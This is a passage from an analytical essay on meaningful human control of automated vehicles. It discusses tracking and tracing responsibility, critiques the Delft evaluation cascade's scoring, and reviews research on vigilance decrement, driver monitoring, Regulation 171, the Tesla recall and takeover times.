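Later work at Delft examined one of these conflicts, again with a cyclist. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts said what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, then watched a video in which a car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time if it keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. The road has solid double yellow lines, so the car may not cross into the opposite lane, which is empty for the moment, and no safe place to pass is in sight.

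The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons, ranging from moral norms to steering and braking. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law, and they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should be able to depart from a traffic rule, within limits, when obeying it strictly would undermine important values.

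A car that followed the two rules of 2019 would stay behind the cyclist, since the law is more distal than the passenger's wish to be on time. By painting a solid line, the authorities took away drivers' discretion to judge when crossing is safe, so the car should not cross merely because safety, the purpose of the line, is more distal than the law. Mecacci and colleagues accept that a human driver may break a rule if this is necessary and proportionate to avoid a substantial risk and the driver is prepared to justify it afterwards. Being late for a meeting hardly meets that standard. They also doubt that automated cars will soon be able to judge such cases, and they deny that designers have the authority to decide them. The interviews are useful evidence of what specialists find reasonable, but the researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and a group chosen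 this way cannot give permission on the public's behalf.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that scores reasons during the drive and makes the car replan when a score falls below a preset threshold. The thresholds determine how far one person's reasons may give way to another's, so the question of who should set them remains.

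### Drivers who do not follow their own reasons

People often fail to do what they intend, and preliminary results from the Delft project suggested that this is true of drivers. Santoni de Sio and colleagues ask why an automated car should have to meet a condition that human drivers do not meet. They respond by calling for more research and better training, which does not answer the question.

A better reply starts from Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that move someone to act, and normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind it are about the ability to act on good reasons. A drug addict has strong motives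 but lacks the ability to act on her reasons to stop. On this reading, if a driver drifts above the speed he meant to keep, a car that tracks his reasons should hold the lower speed, because his lapse is not a reason to go faster. Failure also has different consequences for drivers and cars, since we can blame a driver who ignores a reason he could have acted on, but we cannot blame a car.

Under this reply, someone else must decide what the driver's good reasons are, and the driver may disagree. A car also has little access to reasons beyond a destination and the movements of the wheel and pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer that the car need not understand reasons, because designers can build responses to them into the vehicle or the road. An alcohol interlock, which prevents a drunk driver from starting the engine, serves his interest in staying alive without any model of what he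 wants. Such devices suit reasons that nearly everyone has all the time, but they help less when a driver changes his plans.

### Control without the driver

A car may also follow its designers' reasons perfectly while the person in the driver's seat has no influence over it. Mecacci and colleagues accept this because the theory allows control from a distance. They consider the engineers and policymakers who exercise that control partly responsible for what the car does. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that the people whose reasons the car tracks need not be the people who satisfy the tracing condition.

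Veluwenkamp doubts that tracking can show who is in control. Some ethical theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that moral reasons are the same for everyone. On such theories, if braking would save a cyclist, that is as much a reason for the designer as for the driver, so when the car brakes we cannot tell whose reason it followed. He thinks it most plausible to use tracking only as a standard for the system's behaviour and let tracing alone determine who is responsible. His argument works well for safety, which everyone on the road has reason to want, but less well for destinations, because a driver's reason to go home depends on its being her home. That is why the platoon case seemed to show clearly whose plans the trucks were following.

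Lack of control need not be a problem for the person in the car. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi has no more control over the driving than a passenger on a train, and nobody relies on either of them to prevent a crash. But at Levels 2 and 3 the manufacturer relies on the driver to do so. If the car tracks only its designers' reasons, the driver may have to answer for behaviour that other people chose.

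## Tracing and the person who understands the car

Tracing is the condition that someone both understands the system and accepts moral responsibility for it. Whether a driver can fairly be held responsible for what a car does depends on this condition. Santoni de Sio and colleagues divide the required understanding into theoretical knowledge of how the system works ("know-that") and the practical skill to deal with it ("know-how").

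In the roadworks example, the driver of the Level 2 car would have to know that the software may follow the old white line towards the cones, be able to notice this and steer away in time, and realise that she is answerable if she doesn't. A driver who has studied the manual but cannot stay alert for an hour has the knowledge but not the skill. A skilled driver who believes that the car recognises roadworks lacks the knowledge. A driver who supposes that the maker will answer for everything the car does by itself is unaware of her own responsibility, however well she drives.

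The skill a person needs depends on the task. An engineer who chooses the length of a warning has to know how quickly ordinary drivers can take the wheel, but does not have to be good at it himself. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat tracing as a problem of designing social practices as well as machines. With assisted cruise control, for example, designers must decide which tasks to give the computer, and someone must also find out when drivers are in practice able and motivated to do the rest.

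A person can influence an automated car without having meaningful control of it. A pedestrian who steps onto a zebra crossing makes the car stop, but she may not know how it detects her or what to do if it doesn't. Mecacci and colleagues conclude that designers should ensure that a system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the capability, knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. Taken literally, this would conflict with their own proposal to put pedestrians first at the crossing, and a car should certainly stop for a child who understands nothing about it. It makes more sense to say that the car may respond to the child because a designer who does satisfy tracing decided that it should.

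### A name on a form

Suppose a new car's automation will not switch on until the owner taps "I agree" under a statement that the driver is responsible at all times. The maker can then use her agreement as evidence in court. Agreeing does not improve her skill, and it does not teach her where the car fails unless the statement explains that. If she read the statement, it may have made her aware of her responsibility.

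In their comparison of cars with aircraft and ships, Calvert and colleagues call this nominal responsibility. A manufacturer or the law makes someone responsible, although it may be unreasonable to expect that person to do what the role demands. Professionals can end up in the same position. The pilots in the Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, were formally in command, but they did not know that their aircraft had a new automatic control system and so could not appreciate its capabilities. They failed to intervene when faulty sensors misled it. Poor design and testing also contributed to the crashes.

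In SINTEF's *Automated vehicles how to keep humans in control*, a popular account of the theory, tracing requires someone who directly or indirectly oversees the automated system and is responsible for its behaviour. This wording is too loose because it doesn't require the overseer to understand the system, so the Boeing pilots would satisfy it.

### The maker's knowledge and the driver's responsibility

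Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, looked for a person who satisfied the tracing condition in two Tesla crashes and one crash of an Uber test car. They thought the drivers should have been able to see that others might hold them responsible for failing to intervene. But they presumed the drivers had trusted their cars too much to watch closely, and cited evidence that people generally supervise automation poorly. They therefore doubted that the drivers could properly judge the cars' abilities or their own ability to react.

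The makers had publicly stated that their cars could not handle every situation and that a driver had to watch the road. Calvert and colleagues infer that the designers understood the limits of the whole system, including the driver. But many companies have used such disclaimers to protect themselves against legal and moral blame, so the designers seemed to have little sense of their own responsibility. The makers passed that responsibility to the driver, who could see it but misjudged the system's limits. Calvert and colleagues conclude that nobody met the tracing condition, and they extend this conclusion to cars at Levels 1 to 3 generally.

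The evidence about the makers is weaker than the evidence about drivers. A maker that uses the manual to tell drivers to watch the road is relying on them to do it, but may not know how badly they do it. If the designers did not know, they lacked part of the understanding that tracing requires and needed to do more research on drivers. If they did know, a warning in the manual was a poor response.

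The disclaimers also make it harder to define awareness of responsibility. Calvert and colleagues define it as understanding one's own role as a target of potential moral consequences. A company that writes a disclaimer meets this definition, because it wrote the disclaimer knowing that people may blame it. To exclude such a company, the condition must also require people to accept that the blame would be fair and to let this affect what they build or how they drive.

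On this stronger reading, a maker can cause tracing to fail by refusing responsibility, because then nobody who understood the danger accepted responsibility for it early enough to do something about it. Someone can still deserve blame when tracing fails. A maker that knew about a danger and ought to have accepted responsibility for it can be at fault for refusing, just as a Level 3 user who falls asleep is at fault for sleeping.

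Calvert and colleagues say that makers rely on disclaimers mainly in American-style legal systems, and that in many European countries the authorities that approve vehicles may also be candidates for tracing. Officials at these authorities would have to understand drivers as well as cars. The Dutch driving examiners whom the Delft psychologists consulted thought that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that drivers understood the assistance functions in their cars. If the examiners were right, the approval authorities had not taken on this responsibility.

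### The evaluation cascade

In the Delft team's evaluation cascade, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, an assessor considers four aspects in order:

- Operational control: whether the vehicle is being operated, and how fully
- Human involvement: whether a person takes part, and how much
- Understanding: how well that person can understand and use the system
- Moral responsibility: how well that person can understand their responsibility for it

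The assessor gives each person, such as the driver or a designer, a score for each aspect on a six-point scale from 0 to 5. Only the highest score for each aspect counts, because control may already be secure if one person performs perfectly. The system's final score is the lowest of these highest scores.

In the team's example, a dual-mode vehicle scores 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, 2 for understanding and 2 for moral responsibility. Its overall score is the lowest of these, 2 out of 5. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, this shows how hard it is for designers to build meaningful human control into automated vehicles.

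They credit the 5 and the 4 to the automated system, although their rule counts only human agents. Applied strictly, the rule would give a driverless car 0 for operational control and therefore 0 overall, even if its designers understood it perfectly and accepted full responsibility. The theory allows control without anyone operating the vehicle, so the machine has to count for operational control. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) adapts the cascade in this way, scoring the person and the robot separately on operational control and taking the higher score. It is less clear how an automated system could earn a 4 for the involvement of a human.

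### An engineer and a driver who should fail

The split between knowledge and responsibility is a good test of the method. In an invented example, an engineer at the manufacturer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for moral responsibility, while the driver scores 1 for understanding and 5 for moral responsibility. The scores for operational control and human involvement stay at 5 and 4, as in the dual-mode example.

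| Aspect | Engineer | Driver | Highest score | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Understanding | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Moral responsibility | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, twice the dual-mode vehicle's score, and would score 5 if it had a 5 for human involvement. Yet neither the engineer nor the driver comes close to satisfying tracing. The engineer understands the car but leaves the responsibility to the driver, who accepts it without understanding the car. The cascade takes the highest score for each aspect separately, even when those scores belong to different people, as the two 5s do here.

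Changing the order of the steps would solve this. Tracing requires one person to have both qualities, so the assessor should first take the lower of each person's two scores and then choose the person for whom that number is highest:

- Cascade: the lower of (highest understanding, highest responsibility) = the lower of (5, 5) = 5
- Theory: the higher of (engineer's lower score, driver's lower score) = the higher of (1, 1) = 1

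With the second method, the car's final score falls from 4 to 1. Judged by this method, the cascade's result can be too high but never too low, because the lower of a person's two scores can't exceed the group's highest score on either aspect. The methods agree when the same person scores highest on both aspects.

In the published example, the dual-mode vehicle might deserve only 1 or 0 if the 2 for understanding and the 2 for moral responsibility came from different people. The final 2 may also hide a high score, because once understanding has scored 2, the running minimum stays at 2 even if the driver scores 5 for moral responsibility. A designer therefore can't tell from the result whether drivers need to know more, engineers need to accept more responsibility, or both.

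### Judgements turned into numbers

An assessor who reads the individual scores will notice the split, and specialists recommend reading them. Verhagen and colleagues held a focus group with five experts on meaningful human control. Most considered the cascade valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing, though some thought the cascade missed part of the tracing condition. They agreed that a single final score discards information. They also opposed setting a pass mark, because the scores are subjective and designers should aim for the highest score they can get. One said a threshold would automate a decision that the scores should only inform. All five had published on the concept, four of them on how to put it into practice, so this one discussion doesn't show how the method would fare with regulators or car companies.

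Verhagen and colleagues illustrate the lost information with two operators of firefighting robots. An overloaded operator has critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator looks worse, but his only weakness may be that he cannot interact with the robot while it sends him so much information. The inexperienced operator may fall short in understanding the robot, interacting with it and recognising his responsibility. In that case the overloaded operator would be easier to help, despite his lower score.

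The scores also depend on who gives them. An engineer assessing her own company's car may overestimate how well its drivers understand it. Verhagen and colleagues suggest testing operators instead, by pausing a simulation at random moments to ask them what the robot is doing and by counting how often they intervene when it misjudges a situation. They believe researchers could test drivers of automated cars in a similar way. Moral responsibility is harder to test. Verhagen and colleagues propose interviewing the operator and checking whether outcomes comply with firefighting guidelines, but someone may comply with a guideline out of habit without considering that he is answerable for the result.

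The cascade also has the problem of combining different qualities into one number. It takes the minimum, which preserves the engineer's 1, whereas averaging her 5 and 1 would give 3 and make her look moderately good at both. But taking the minimum still assumes that a 3 for understanding is comparable to a 3 for moral responsibility, and the scale gives no reason to think so. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a car and reach different final scores because one marks responsibility more strictly.

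In their version for firefighting, Verhagen and colleagues score only the operator on the last three aspects. This prevents the error in the invented example, because knowledge and responsibility always belong to the same person, but it ignores a designer who satisfies tracing on their own. One of their experts noted that meaningful control by either the operator or the designer can be enough.

### Can several people satisfy tracing together?

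Santoni de Sio and colleagues would ideally like more than one person to have both qualities, and they say that several people may be in control of a system to different extents. So a driver and a designer may each meet the condition to some degree, but if the driver has only one quality and the designer has only the other, neither meets it.

This may demand too much of one person. In a car company, one engineer may know where the radar fails, a psychologist may know how long drivers take to look up, and the directors who accept responsibility may know neither. If one person had to know all of this, perhaps no car would satisfy tracing, and the condition could not be used to distinguish careful makers from careless ones. The Delft researchers themselves sometimes treat groups as agents. Santoni de Sio and colleagues want "persons and institutions" to remain in control, and Calvert and colleagues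 assessed each car's designers and manufacturers as one party.

But combining different people's qualities to meet the condition would defeat its purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers knew its limits and whose commanders accepted responsibility. That case would meet the condition, and so would the engineer and the driver in the invented example. Splitting knowledge and responsibility between people also makes crashes more likely. An engineer who knows that a four-second warning is too short has little reason to lengthen it if she regards crashes as the driver's concern. The driver has good reason to want a longer warning but does not know he needs one.

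A single person also needs less knowledge than the objection assumes. Tracing requires someone to appreciate what the car can do, which is possible without knowing how the radar works. A head of safety can satisfy tracing by using the findings of the engineer and the psychologist, provided that she receives them before deciding whether to release the car, has the authority to keep it off the market, and accepts responsibility if she releases it. Makers find it much harder to share their knowledge with drivers, who may have read a manual months earlier and then have to apply it within seconds.

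If the head of safety satisfies tracing, the driver's incompetence does not leave a responsibility gap, because she knew he might fail and can fairly be held responsible for relying on him. But he may still hit a member of the road crew. Besides having someone suitable to blame, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the people along the whole chain to be capable of their tasks. At Level 2, this includes a driver who has to watch a car that rarely makes a mistake.

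## Supervision and the limits of human vigilance

On a quiet motorway, a Level 2 car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, so the driver has little to do except watch the road, usually finding nothing wrong. The driver has to keep watching anyway, because if the system fails without warning, there may be only a few seconds to notice that the car is following the wrong line.

A driver supervising an automated car can fail in several ways. *Vigilance* is the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long time, and a driver who starts daydreaming after forty minutes has lost it. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on, including what nearby cars are about to do and whether the automation is on. A driver who has just looked up from her phone may be alert but still lack it. *Trust* is the driver's expectation that the car will handle the situation. She may see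 traffic cones in good time and do nothing because she assumes the car has detected them too. Researchers call it complacency when trust leads people to check a machine less than they should.

A driver who trusts the car too much may look away and lose track of the traffic. Calvert and colleagues describe a different sequence, in which monitoring demands so little of drivers that their situation awareness declines, and inattention and distraction follow. They think this comes from how human cognition works and is not purely the driver's choice. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), a Delft paper, summarises a workshop of 11 experts from universities, industry and government, who broadly agreed that many drivers overtrust their cars at Levels 2 and 3 and that some do not know which mode the car is in. These views are informed opinion, and the measurements come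 from psychology laboratories and instrumented cars.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the echoes of German submarines. They were trained and had every reason to do well, but they missed more echoes the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his first results in 1948.

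Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step every second, and participants had to report each time it skipped a step. According to Gizmodo, there were about 12 skips in half an hour, so nearly all of the 1,800 movements were ordinary. Some participants watched for two hours without a break.

Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in an American study of tank crews. Psychologists have since found this *vigilance decrement* in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Most of a driver's decline in vigilance may therefore happen during an ordinary commute.

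Mackworth also tried to prevent the decrement. A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call after an hour urging participants to try harder improved it sharply. But when he told participants to be especially alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, they did no better. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, attributes the effect of the call to the interruption, since urging people to be attentive did not help. Telling them how well they were doing did help. So there is little reason to expect much from a manual that tells drivers to stay attentive, but an alert during the drive might work.

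Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a long watch. People may become worse at telling a signal from an ordinary event, or more reluctant to report a signal when in doubt, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. They may also stop paying attention for a while, either by looking away or by thinking about something else with their eyes still on the display. Only looking away is easy to observe from outside, which limits what a camera in a car can detect.

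### Why a better system is harder to supervise

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer, and they take longer to respond to those they detect. As engineers make a Level 2 system more reliable, the driver therefore has less reason to expect an error and is more likely to miss one or respond late.

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, using chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask him to check that it is working. She argued that he will not monitor the controller effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

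Taking over also requires more of the operator than ordinary control does. Something has probably gone wrong, so the process needs unusual actions, but the operator's skills have faded through lack of practice and he lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, whereas a driver who takes over in an emergency has only seconds. Automatic control can even hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A lane-keeping system that steers smoothly along an old white line gives the driver no obvious sign that it is failing.

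Citing Mackworth, Lisanne Bainbridge called it "humanly impossible" to monitor effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. This is stronger than his results justify, because his participants still reported most of the clock pointer's skips at the end of two hours. Even a few misses may be too many for the operator of a plant that could explode or a driver at 110 km/h, but a person who catches most errors still makes the system safer.

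Better automation can make driving safer even if it makes the driver less vigilant, depending on how far her vigilance falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car makes 100 dangerous errors in a million kilometres and its driver catches 95, leaving 5. New software reduces the errors to 10. If the driver becomes complacent and catches only 7, 3 remain and driving is safer. If she catches only 4, 6 remain and driving is more dangerous. In both cases she is more likely to miss any given error than before. A maker can therefore truthfully claim that its system has fewer crashes even though drivers supervise it less well.

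### Forty minutes in a simulator

The decrement also occurred in a simulated automated car, although a motorway is more varied than Mackworth's clock. In Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. They watched for vehicles that had stopped at junctions with their front ends sticking out into the lane, which the car would not detect. They detected fewer of these hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. By the end they were detecting 30 percent fewer than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). The participants also found the task demanding and stressful, although they were not driving.

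In a follow-up, 60 students watched for the same kind of hazard under easier and harder conditions. They missed more hazards when stopped vehicles appeared every two seconds instead of every four, and when they could not predict which side of the road the next one would be on. The researchers concluded that supervision overloads drivers and that boredom is not the main problem. But the heavier load lowered detection throughout the drive and did not make it decline significantly faster, so load does not explain the decline very well. Nearly all of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second.

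These experiments are closer to the clock test than to driving. In the follow-up, each vehicle was visible through fog for about a third of a second, and the students responded by pressing a button. Level 2 drivers do not have to judge 15 or 30 parked cars a minute. The 2018 experiment also had no manual drivers for comparison, and people who steer for themselves get tired too. The Texas Tech team later made that comparison. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team found no significant overall difference between manual and Level 2 drivers, but that the Level 2 drivers' performance declined more over the 40 minutes. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from harmless ones.

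To observe real driving responses, Lee and colleagues had 48 drivers use a simulator of city streets, by day and after dark, with and without hands-off Level 2 automation. Each drive included six events, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, and half of these events became hazards. When driving manually, most participants acted before an event became dangerous, but with the automation on they tended to wait until it had.

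This may be a loss of anticipation, but the instructions may also explain it. Lee and colleagues told participants to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, and touching the brake switched it off. A driver who followed that instruction had a reason not to slow down for a pedestrian who might stop at the kerb. Owners of real cars have a similar but weaker reason, because they have to switch the system back on after braking early. The experiment may also have understated the problem for owners, because Lee and colleagues had warned participants that the system could not detect any hazards.

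### Drivers on real roads

Recordings of ordinary driving avoid artificial tasks, and most show drivers doing other things once the automation is on. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, combined four sets of such recordings. Drivers took up secondary tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when a Level 2 system was active than when it was available but switched off. Some of the difference may come from drivers using the system on easy roads, where they would feel free to pick up a phone anyway.

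That explanation is less convincing for roads with junctions, where traffic can cross the car's path. In *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, researchers at Virginia Tech report that drivers on those roads looked away more with Level 2 active on all of the study's measures, including the number of glances and the longest single glance.

Drivers' habits also change as they gain experience with automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, gave 29 drivers in three groups cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that in the second fortnight the drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In two groups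 this became more common over the month, and in the third it was common from the start. An earlier IIHS trial with 20 volunteers found a similar change, which Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Using Vehicle Safety Assistance Tech Lose Focus on the Road* (2020) attributes to growing trust. The samples are small, but the pattern is what one would expect from complacency, since drivers who go a few weeks without trouble learn to see looking away as harmless.

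Other field data make drivers look much better. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, an MIT study, recorded Tesla owners over 323,384 miles, about a third of that distance on Autopilot. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified about 8,700 "tricky situations". According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary for the technology site Slashdot, the driver acted in anticipation in 90.6 percent of these situations and reacted quickly in 4.5 percent, while the remaining 4.9 percent fell under "other". The researchers found no slow or missed responses and concluded that the drivers had maintained "functional vigilance".

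The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* argued that the result fell well short of settling the safety concerns. There is good reason to agree, because the researchers looked for tricky situations among disengagements, which are mostly moments when a driver had already decided to act. If a driver was reading a message while the car drifted towards a barrier and then corrected itself, Autopilot stayed engaged and the episode did not count. The study shows that drivers who take over usually do so in good time, but not how often drivers fail to take over when they should.

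MIT researchers later measured where Autopilot drivers were looking around 290 takeovers that the drivers had initiated, as Input reported. Before taking over, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did afterwards. According to passages of the paper quoted by Daily Quiddity (2021), they did not make up for this with longer glances ahead. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a driver may look away often and still look up in time for nearly everything that happens, but she may miss a dangerous event that begins just after she looks down.

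The largest recent collection has the same limitation as the first MIT study. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) gathered 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, many of them volunteers who contributed their own recordings, and examined the 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6 percent of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the automation switched off. Most were therefore not waiting for the system to disengage, but this is limited evidence of vigilance because braking itself switches the system off, every clip contains a takeover by definition, and the recordings do not measure gaze. Taking over did not always end the danger at once. In 78.5 percent of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the two came closer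 to colliding in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

In an experiment for the AAA Foundation (2023), an American road safety charity, Level 2 raised drivers' workload, and the researchers suggest that drivers may pay more attention to the road with automation than without it. But the students in Greenlee's simulator were also working hard, and they still missed hazards. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, found that people who had looked away for longer were no slower to detect an imminent hazard once it was in front of them. This suggests that an obvious danger attracts attention by itself if the driver's eyes are on the road. The result is less informative about a faded lane marking, which does not look dangerous until the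 car follows it.

Supervision may fail even when it is someone's job. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. Calvert and colleagues note that its sensors had detected her six seconds earlier, but Uber had disabled the emergency braking and had not designed the system to alert the operator. According to the investigators, the operator was distracted, took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before the collision and braked only after it.

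### What the car can measure

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. The cheapest method uses a sensor in the steering column that measures twisting force, or torque. A driver who holds the wheel usually turns it slightly, so if the sensor detects no torque for a while, the car prompts her to put her hands on the wheel. Newer cars may have a touch-sensitive steering wheel rim, an infrared camera pointed at the driver's face, or both.

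| Method | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | A force turning the wheel | Hands that rest lightly, eyes that are elsewhere, a weight hung on the rim |
| Touch-sensitive rim | Contact with the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera on head and gaze | The direction in which the driver faces or looks | Whether she takes in what she sees |
| Camera on eyelids | Signs of drowsiness | A driver who is awake and thinking about something else |

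In the 2016 Tesla crash described earlier, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and that its steering torque sensor had registered the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB called steering torque a poor substitute for measuring engagement, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

A camera comes closer to measuring attention, since a driver looking at her lap cannot see traffic cones ahead. But most monitoring systems still rely on a single sign, such as how long the eyes stay closed or which way the head points, according to the 2026 paper *Confidence-driven adaptive time window for real-time driver fatigue detection*. None of these signs shows whether the driver would recognise that the automation had failed without warning.

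### Regulation 171 and the Autopilot recall

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems in Europe and in other countries that apply it. It holds the driver responsible for driving and requires the car to check that she stays engaged by monitoring her hands and eyes. If she looks away for too long, the car must warn her, make the warnings more insistent and finally stop. If she repeatedly ignores the warnings, the car must disable the system for the rest of the trip. The first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but later amendments allow hands-off driving on motorways, where the car relies mainly on a camera to check that the driver is supervising.

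The United States has no equivalent approval before sale, so its road safety agency, NHTSA, has to act afterwards. It spent more than two years investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit obstacles such as parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars through a software update. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the automated steering, and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.

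NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that Tesla's checks on drivers had been too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. In many of the crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the obstacle. At the same time, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had continued to crash and owners could decline or reverse part of it. That inquiry was still open in 2025.

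### Attention or the look of it

The case for monitoring drivers starts with the clearest change in their behavior at Level 2 on real roads, which is that they look away and do other things. A camera system can detect and interrupt this within seconds. Mackworth's experiments give some reason to expect the interruption to help, since both a telephone call and feedback improved performance. Glaser's result suggests that a driver who has looked back at the road will notice an obvious hazard about as quickly as one who never looked away.

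In a report by the German car industry's association, VDA, drivers with hands-off systems looked at the road at least as much as drivers with hands-on systems, and did not take longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. The report's explanation is that monitoring drivers' gaze can make up for the physical disadvantage of having their hands off the wheel. But the association represents the companies that sell these systems, and Lee and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures when they had their hands on the wheel.

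The case against camera monitoring is that people can pass a check on their attention without paying attention. Bainbridge wrote that a traditional way to keep plant operators attentive was to make them write down instrument readings at intervals, but that this did not work reliably because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A driver can likewise learn to glance up often enough to pass the camera's check. Even a driver who never looks down may stop taking things in. The students in the follow-up experiment had handed over their phones and watches and had little to look at except the road, but their detection still fell within twenty minutes. A camera would probably have classified most of them as attentive.

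Supporters and critics of driver-monitoring cameras are each right about a different kind of failure. A camera can do a good deal to reduce phone use, which matters because a driver who is reading cannot see the road. Nobody has shown that it prevents the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time, in drivers whose eyes are already on the road. Glance data cannot show this, because they record only where drivers look, which is the behavior the camera enforces. To find out, researchers would have to make the automation fail without warning late in a long drive and compare drivers with and without monitoring, counting only those who were looking ahead when it failed.

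A camera also produces a record. If a driver has faced forward for an hour and then follows the old white line into the cones, the record may show her watching the road even though she had stopped noticing what was on it. An investigator could take this as proof that she had every chance to intervene.

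## Takeover requests and the time a driver needs

A carmaker can reasonably rely on a Level 3 driver to take over while she is reading or watching a film only if the car can detect early enough that she will need to, and if an ordinary person can switch to driving in the time the car gives her.

### From the phone to the wheel

Suppose a Level 3 driver is reading on her phone when her car approaches roadworks and sounds a takeover request. She has to notice the tone, which may take a moment if the article is absorbing, and look up. Then she has to make sense of the scene, with cones running across her lane, yellow lines over white ones, and a lorry alongside on the left. She decides whether to brake or change lanes, puts down the phone, and moves her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedal. Finally, she has to steady the car at the right speed and in the right lane without hitting the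 lorry.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) describe much the same sequence. Researchers can time several parts of it, such as how long drivers take to look at the road or put their hands on the wheel. The steps may overlap. Drivers can grab the wheel out of habit before they understand what is happening on the road, and a simulator's sensors can't detect whether they have understood it.

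Most experiments report *takeover time*, which runs from the request to the driver's first intervention, usually a press on the brake or a turn of the wheel. *Takeover quality* is how well she drives from then on, judged by how hard she brakes, how close she comes to other vehicles, and whether she crashes. A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second and hits a lorry has a short takeover time but poor takeover quality.

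### What 129 studies measured

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause because the rest of the experiment stays the same.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Evidence |
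|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
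| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |

A driver reading from a screen fixed in the car is only about 0.3 seconds slower to take over than one with nothing to do. Holding the device adds more than a second, presumably because the driver has to put it down.

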